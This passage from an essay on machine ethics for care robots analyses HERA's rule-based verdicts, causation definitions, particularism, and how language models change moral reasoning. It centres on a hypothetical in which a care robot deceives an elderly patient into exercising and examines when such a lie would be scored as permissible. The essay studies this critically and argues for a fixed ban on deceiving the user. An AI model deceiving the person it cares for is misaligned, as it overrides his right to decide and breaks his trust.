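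8. **Debrief everyone.** The researchers explain who controlled the robot and that it argued for an assigned side, present the best arguments for the other side, and let people withdraw their data.

Choosing when to debrief people is difficult. If the debriefing comes straight after the conversation, the follow-up also measures the debriefing's effect. If it comes two weeks later, people spend that time with a view they may have got from a robot following instructions they didn't know about. Miniota and colleagues told users on the same day that the robot had an operator and let them meet that person, which was easy because the study had no follow-up. Teng and colleagues' article describes no debriefing.

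A reasonable compromise is to tell participants, before they consent, that the robot may argue for a view its designers chose and that they will get a full explanation after the second session. The warning may make them a little harder to persuade. Anyone who drops out should get the explanation by post or email. A nurse who says after the first session that she now plans to mislead a real patient should get it immediately.

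## Where rule-based moral reasoning fails

Ethicists who score Immanuel's arguments will rarely find a logical error if the verdicts come from a checker such as HERA. They are more likely to object to a choice a programmer made before the checker ran, or to a consideration the model cannot represent.

### The judgment that comes before the rules

In HERA's model of the lie, Mr. Smith's health is worth 5, his staying unwell −5 and his false belief −1. Suppose the false belief costs c instead of 1. The lie then scores 5 − c and honesty −5, so the utilitarian principle permits the lie as long as

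5 − c ≥ −5, or c ≤ 10

A programmer could treat the deception as nine times as bad as Lindner and colleagues do and still get the same verdict. But the threshold of 10, which makes the verdict look robust, depends on two other choices about how to score honesty. One is whether Mr. Smith staying unwell counts as a loss or as zero, since he is unwell already. The other is whether honesty gets credit for sparing him a false belief. Lindner and colleagues give no such credit in their lying model, although their trolley and boat models count avoiding a death as a gain equal to the loss from a death.

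| Value of staying unwell | Credit for avoiding the false belief | Highest c at which the lie is permitted |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | none | 10 |
| −5 | c | 5 |
| 0 | none | 5 |
| 0 | c | 2.5 |

None of these four is a mistake, but at c = 4 the first three permit the lie and the last forbids it. Double effect has its own threshold because its proportionality test counts only the effects of the lie, 5 − c, and requires a total above 0. The lie therefore fails that test when c is 5 or more, regardless of what honesty would lead to.

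The deontological principle has no threshold, since it depends only on whether the programmer has labelled the act bad. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) shows that, in an explanation, the label Bad(lying) is therefore by itself both the necessary and the sufficient reason for the verdict. If the nurse asks why Jonas may not lie, the robot can only answer that lying is bad. The rule is still useful in a long plan, because it stops a planner from including a lie at any step, but it can't help anyone decide whether this particular lie should be labelled bad.

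A label can also enter a model by accident. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, object to trolley models in which killing the one person is a built-in effect of pulling the lever, because this makes pulling it much like shooting someone. Other programs compare the world before and after an action and attribute every change to the agent. If a hitman shot one of the people on the track before the trolley turned, such a program would blame the bystander at the lever for that death too. Sarmiento and colleagues recommend giving the lever an effect only on the trolley and letting the program trace what follows. This is better, but the programmer has to write down more events and could leave out something that matters in any of them.

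In Jeremy, a program by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen that Misselhorn (2024) describes in *Machine Ethics in Care*, the user supplies the numbers. For each person affected, the user enters a score from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant) and a probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Suppose the nurse gives the lie a score of 1 for Mr. Smith, with high probability (0.8), and −1 for his daughter, with medium probability (0.5). The lie's total is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which is higher than the 0 she gives honesty. If she thinks Mr. Smith is unlikely to benefit (0.2), the total is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and honesty scores higher. Misselhorn points out that users may underestimate the harm to others when they expect to gain something themselves.

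Sensors would remove some of that bias. Christopher Cloos's proposed Utilibot, which Misselhorn also discusses, would judge the effects of its actions from its user's pulse, blood pressure, heart trace and blood oxygen. These measurements wouldn't show how Mr. Smith feels about being deceived, so better data about his heart could tilt the verdict towards the lie.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, defend explicit rules and are not much worried by the workload, because an ordinary car already runs on more than 100,000 lines of code and engineers know how to debug large rule-based systems. But engineers debugging a car know what the brakes should do, while there is no agreed value of c to check the model against.

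The better defence of hand modelling is that people make these judgments anyway, usually without noticing, and writing them into a model lets others dispute them. With the original numbers, Immanuel could tell the nurse, "Jonas should lie, unless you think misleading Mr. Smith is more than twice as bad as leaving him unwell." She may find the comparison odd, but she can see what the verdict depends on.

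### The man in the boat

In the story of the sinking boat, the heaviest person dies whether or not the crew throw him overboard to save the other three. Lindner and colleagues model this with three equations, in which ∨ means "or":

- ship_sinks := ¬throw
- big_man_dies := throw ∨ ship_sinks
- three_die := ship_sinks

The big man's death has a utility of −1 and the other three deaths −3, while their survival has utilities of +1 and +3, respectively. The crew intend the other three to live.

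If the crew throw the man overboard, the ship stays afloat, he dies and the three survive. HERA tests whether the throw caused his death by setting *throw* to false. The ship then sinks and he dies anyway, so by the but-for test the throw did not cause his death. Throwing him satisfies all five conditions of double effect and also the do-no-harm principle, since by that test it causes nothing bad.

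The verdict may well be right. The man loses only a few minutes of life, and most of the people Kuhnert and colleagues asked found this story easier than the trolley problem. But the explanation is wrong. A robot that told his widow throwing him into the sea hadn't caused his death would sound either stupid or dishonest. It would have to say the same if the crew had shot him and then pushed the body overboard, because the equations would be identical.

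Philosophers and computer scientists have better definitions of causation than the but-for test. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, starts from a story in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. Halpern's definition lets us hold some other facts as they actually were when we apply the test. Billy's rock didn't actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and suppose Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle doesn't shatter, so her throw was a cause.

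In the boat, one can freeze the fact that the ship didn't sink. Without the throw, the man then lives, so throwing him did cause his death. Running HERA's principles again with this definition gives a mixed result:

| | But-for test | Halpern's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Does throwing him cause his death? | No | Yes |
| Does his death cause the rescue? | No | No |
| Total utility of what the throw causes | 3 | −1 + 3 = 2 |
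| Do no harm | permits | forbids |
| Double effect | permits | permits |

Double effect still permits the throw because the lighter boat saves the three, and they would be just as safe if the man swam to shore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of closeness, where some harms are so close to the means that it seems artificial to call them side effects. In response, Warren Quinn asks whether the agent deliberately involves someone in order to achieve a goal through their involvement. The crew plainly do that to the big man. For Quinn, this doesn't settle whether the throw is permissible, but it means that the crew need a stronger justification than if his death were incidental. Lindner and Bentzen's Kantian test would go further and forbid the throw because none of the crew's goals is good for him, as long as the programmer listed the throw as something that affects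 him.

Halpern's method also has a drawback, because freezing the ship means imagining that an overloaded boat stays afloat with everybody in it. Sarmiento and colleagues object to such unrealistic scenarios, and quote Halpern's own admission that fixing a fact in the rock example is "sort of violating the way the world works". They prefer the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. Being thrown overboard was enough to kill the man, so it counts as a cause without anyone having to imagine an impossible situation.

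Neither definition can make up for a fact that the programmer leaves out. Suppose someone shortens the boat model by dropping the ship and writing that the man dies whether or not the crew throw him. That is true, but it leaves nothing to freeze, so under Halpern's definition the throw is no longer a cause. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) makes the general point that whether one event causes another can depend on the model. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) has an example in which an earlier Halpern–Pearl definition improves on the but-for test in one model and agrees with it in another. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) still builds on Halpern's 2015 definition and lists several later rivals. Any of these definitions would make HERA's explanations more believable, but would not necessarily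 change its verdicts.

### Reasons the models leave out

Immanuel's 30 listeners gave between 16 and 32 different arguments per story. Some of these, such as that the lie is useful or that lying is bad in itself, are easy to assign to an ethical framework, but many others in Wächter and Lindner's list are not. Listeners said seven times that Mr. Smith alone is responsible for his health. They said nine times that Maximilian, the childcare robot, should act on his instructions, and three times that the parent is the child's legal guardian. Two people worried about how the decision in the mine would affect the robot that had to make it.

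A utilitarian can reply that the model can count anything people care about as a consequence. Betrayed trust, for instance, could have a utility of −6, so the lie would score −1 + 5 − 6 = −2, still better than −5 for honesty. This works reasonably well for trust but badly for the claim that Mr. Smith's health is his own responsibility, because that claim is about who gets to decide, not about another consequence to add to the total. If he had asked Jonas to trick him, the objection would disappear entirely. An argument system that gives the patient's wishes priority comes closer to what those listeners meant.

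HERA's basic models also don't represent people. Suppose the lie to Mr. Smith made his neighbour healthy instead of him. The variables, equations and utilities could all stay the same, and then the verdicts under the utilitarian principle, the Pareto principle and double effect would too. Most people would think it much worse to deceive one man for another's benefit. The Kantian models distinguish the two cases because they list who is affected by what. But they can't represent that Jonas lives with Mr. Smith and is supposed to look after him, so they would give the same verdict if a stranger told the same lie by telephone.

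The result also depends on when the story ends. In HERA's model it ends when Mr. Smith gets healthy. Suppose the programmer scores each month separately, and Mr. Smith finds out about the lie after the first month. From then on he neither exercises nor believes what Jonas tells him about his pills, which scores −8 a month, while honesty scores −5 every month.

| Total after | Lie | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
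| 1 month | 4 | −5 |
| 3 months | −12 | −15 |
| 4 months | −20 | −20 |
| 5 months | −28 | −25 |

A utilitarian robot would recommend the lie if it considered only the next three months, but honesty if it considered the next five. Models could cover longer periods, since the planning version of HERA already handles timed events. But consequences are "essentially unbounded in space and time", a phrase Misselhorn quotes, so someone always has to choose where the model stops.

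### Do moral reasons follow rules?

Some philosophers think that more variables won't help, because morality isn't a matter of rules. This view is called particularism, and its best-known defender is Jonathan Dancy. The main argument for it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains, is that the same fact can count for an act in one case, against it in another, and not at all in a third. For example, the fact that a remark would be funny is usually a reason to make it, but at some funerals it isn't. The same seems true of causing a false belief. Giving Mr. Smith a false belief about the junkyard counts against the lie, but giving him one about his plans for Saturday may count in favor of a lie that sets up a surprise party.

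HERA can treat the same feature as bad in one case and good in another. Each story has its own utilities, so a programmer can give a false belief a utility of −1 in the junkyard model and +1 in the party model. A particularist would answer that the programmer is then making the moral judgment by recognizing how the two cases differ. I think that is correct, but the objection becomes serious only when a robot has to reuse old values in a new situation without a programmer to check them.

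*Ethics without reasons?* (Crisp, 2007) replies that Dancy's examples involve reasons that aren't ultimate. Perhaps false beliefs matter only when they wrong someone, while deceiving people in ways they wouldn't accept always counts against an act. Crisp also finds it very hard to see how some principles could vary with context, such as the principle that causing an animal to suffer counts against an act. If Crisp is right, the programmer's mistake was to assign the −1 to the wrong feature of the act.

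Kim, Hooker and Donaldson argue that moral thinking needs rules because it generalises. Someone who understands why it is wrong for Jane to lie gratuitously to Mary also understands why it is wrong for Mary to lie gratuitously to Jane. They add that particularists themselves accept that people use rules, and that a rule-based theory needn't treat every case alike. This is a fair reply, but it relies heavily on the word "gratuitously", and the nurse wants to know whether Jonas's lie is gratuitous.

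Kim, Hooker and Donaldson's own method keeps the moral principle apart from the facts. The principle yields a statement that must be true for the act to be ethical, and evidence then shows whether it is true. For example, one may not make another person's ethical plans impossible without that person's informed consent. In Mr. Smith's case, the result depends on how someone writes his plan. If it is "stay in my chair", the lie passes, because he could hear the junkyard story and stay there anyway. If it is "decide about exercise on the basis of what Jonas honestly tells me", the lie makes his plan impossible and fails. They acknowledge that verdicts about coercion depend on this kind of wording, so the modelling problem recurs in how plans are described.

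Misselhorn's more modest answer is that writing down all of morality may be impossible, but a care robot needs only the part that concerns care, and it may be possible to write rules for one field. The encyclopedia adds that principles can guide people even if applying them takes judgment. That defence doesn't apply to a robot built only on rules, because a program has to turn its principles into exact steps. On the other hand, a robot that lacks moral sensitivity may still need principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes as "at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not require".

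### When duties conflict

W. D. Ross held that moral duties can outweigh one another, but he gave no general rule for which takes priority. A program that has only the duties therefore needs another way to choose between them. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) considers a recommendation that would help a student pass a test but would use other students' data without their consent. The consequences favour the recommendation, but a rule about data forbids it. The paper describes this as a moral dilemma in which neither choice is morally inferior. Yet its system gives the recommendation an acceptability of 0 because every argument for making it is attacked. The score alone doesn't explain why the other students' privacy should matter more than the test.

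The Andersons tried to learn the missing rule from experts. In one of the cases Misselhorn recounts, a patient refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons, understanding that this may lead to complications that aren't very serious. Each option gets a score from −2 to 2 for how well it fulfils three duties:

| | Respect autonomy | Avoid harm | Do good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 2 | −1 | −1 |
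| Keep persuading | −1 | 1 | 1 |

From only four cases of this type, a program derived a principle that judged the other 14 correctly. The Andersons later developed a system that produced a rule for medication reminders, under which an act is preferable if it meets any one of three conditions. The first is that the act does better by at least 1 on avoiding harm, and only the third involves autonomy. On the scores above, persuading does better by 2 on avoiding harm, so under the rule, the nurse should keep trying however deeply the patient objects. The rule was meant for deciding when to notify a doctor about a missed pill, where little autonomy is at stake, and it could be dangerous in other settings.

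Misselhorn's main objection is that it would be paternalistic for a group of experts to fix the weights for everyone who needs care, because reasonable people weigh these duties differently. Misselhorn instead proposes a "moral avatar", a care system that learns from practice scenarios how its user ranks values such as privacy, health and independence, and lets the user overrule it at any time. This would suit someone who is physically frail but mentally well. If Mr. Smith cares more about independence than about his heart, his robot would remind him about exercise less often.

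An avatar would have little justification for telling the junkyard story, since it is supposed to act on Mr. Smith's values and he has never asked anyone to trick him. If it told the story anyway, he couldn't use his right to overrule it, because he wouldn't know he was being deceived. The ban on deceiving the user would therefore have to be a fixed rule rather than one more value to learn, and the only exception would be deception he had agreed to beforehand.

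### Can a machine answer for its verdict?

Even if Immanuel's verdict and explanation were perfect, some people would say that it doesn't understand them. Robohub's article on ethical robots uses a four-level scale by the philosopher James Moor. From lowest to highest, the levels are machines that merely have good or bad effects, machines designed to avoid bad effects, machines that can reason about ethics, and "full ethical agents", which can make moral judgments and justify them. The article puts its own robot on the third level and describes a huge gulf between that level and the fourth.

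By that description, Immanuel seems to partly qualify for the top level, since HERA produces a verdict and the robot can cite the condition that failed. But nobody would hold Immanuel accountable if Mr. Smith had a heart attack, so full moral agency must require more than giving a justification. Misselhorn's requirements are stricter and include consciousness, free will, responsibility and the ability to reflect on one's own reasoning.

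Misselhorn accepts that machines lack these things but argues that they can still be moral agents in a functional sense. A chess program takes in a position and chooses a move without wanting to win, and a care robot can similarly take in a moral situation and choose an option. The robot's outputs count as moral only because people have a moral practice they can use to interpret them, just as a chatbot's statement that apples are healthy has meaning because people eat apples. Such an agent follows the norms it is given without challenging them. For example, HERA can check the lie against the principle of double effect but can't assess whether the principle is a good one.

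This seems enough for a robot that helps a nurse think, but it isn't enough for one that acts alone, because a functional agent bears no responsibility and someone must be responsible for what it does. With HERA, the candidates are at least easy to identify: one person chose the principle, another wrote the model, and the care service put the robot in Mr. Smith's living room.

### What language models change

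A language model removes much of the modelling work because it can bring up Mr. Smith's trust, his daughter, his right to decide about his own body and what will happen when he finds out, without needing a variable for each. This largely solves the problem of missing reasons for a robot meant to help people reflect.

Some part of the system still has to do the weighing. In HERA, anyone can change the value of c and see that the verdict flips at 10. A tester can ask a language model how bad the deception would have to be before it changed its advice, but the number it gives may not match its behavior. To find where the advice actually changes, the tester would have to give the model a series of stories in which the deception ranges from a harmless fib to a cruel lie.

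Rules written in ordinary prose also depend on labels. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a written constitution for a "deontological agent" that strictly forbids acts such as murder, torture and coercion, and distinguishes intended harm from foreseen harm. Nobody has to mark an act as bad in a file, but the language model still has to classify it, for example when judging whether it is coercion to make an old man exercise by telling him his robot will be scrapped. That classification does the same job as the programmer's label, and it might be different tomorrow. The constitution also requires its norms to avoid genuine contradictions, a sensible demand that Ross would have thought impossible to meet in full.

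A language model can give the same causal judgment as most people, that the crew killed the man in the boat. It may also pick up a human tendency that a formal test lacks. Joshua Knobe's research, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses under double effect, found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. For example, people might say that a bystander who diverts a trolley onto a worker to spare a rare wildflower intends the worker's death, but that one who does it to save five people merely foresees it. A model trained on human writing could classify an act as wrong, describe the harm as intended for that reason, and then cite the intention as the reason the act is wrong. Designers can check for this by varying how worthwhile the goal is while keeping the story's causal structure fixed.

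Kim, Hooker and Donaldson object more broadly to learned morality because facts about what people do or approve of can't by themselves show what anyone ought to do. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and soon repeated their racism. Current models behave far better, but the objection still applies because it concerns whether a model's moral judgments are justified. Training on professional ethicists' judgments wouldn't answer it, since studies have found biases in their intuitions too. Someone would still need a principle for deciding which human judgments the model should learn from.

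Responsibility is harder to trace with a language model than with a HERA robot. If a HERA robot recommended lying to Mr. Smith, someone could show his daughter the line with the −1 and tell her who typed it. With a language model, a company trained the model, a designer wrote the prompt and a nurse described the case, but none of them decided how much it matters to deceive her father.
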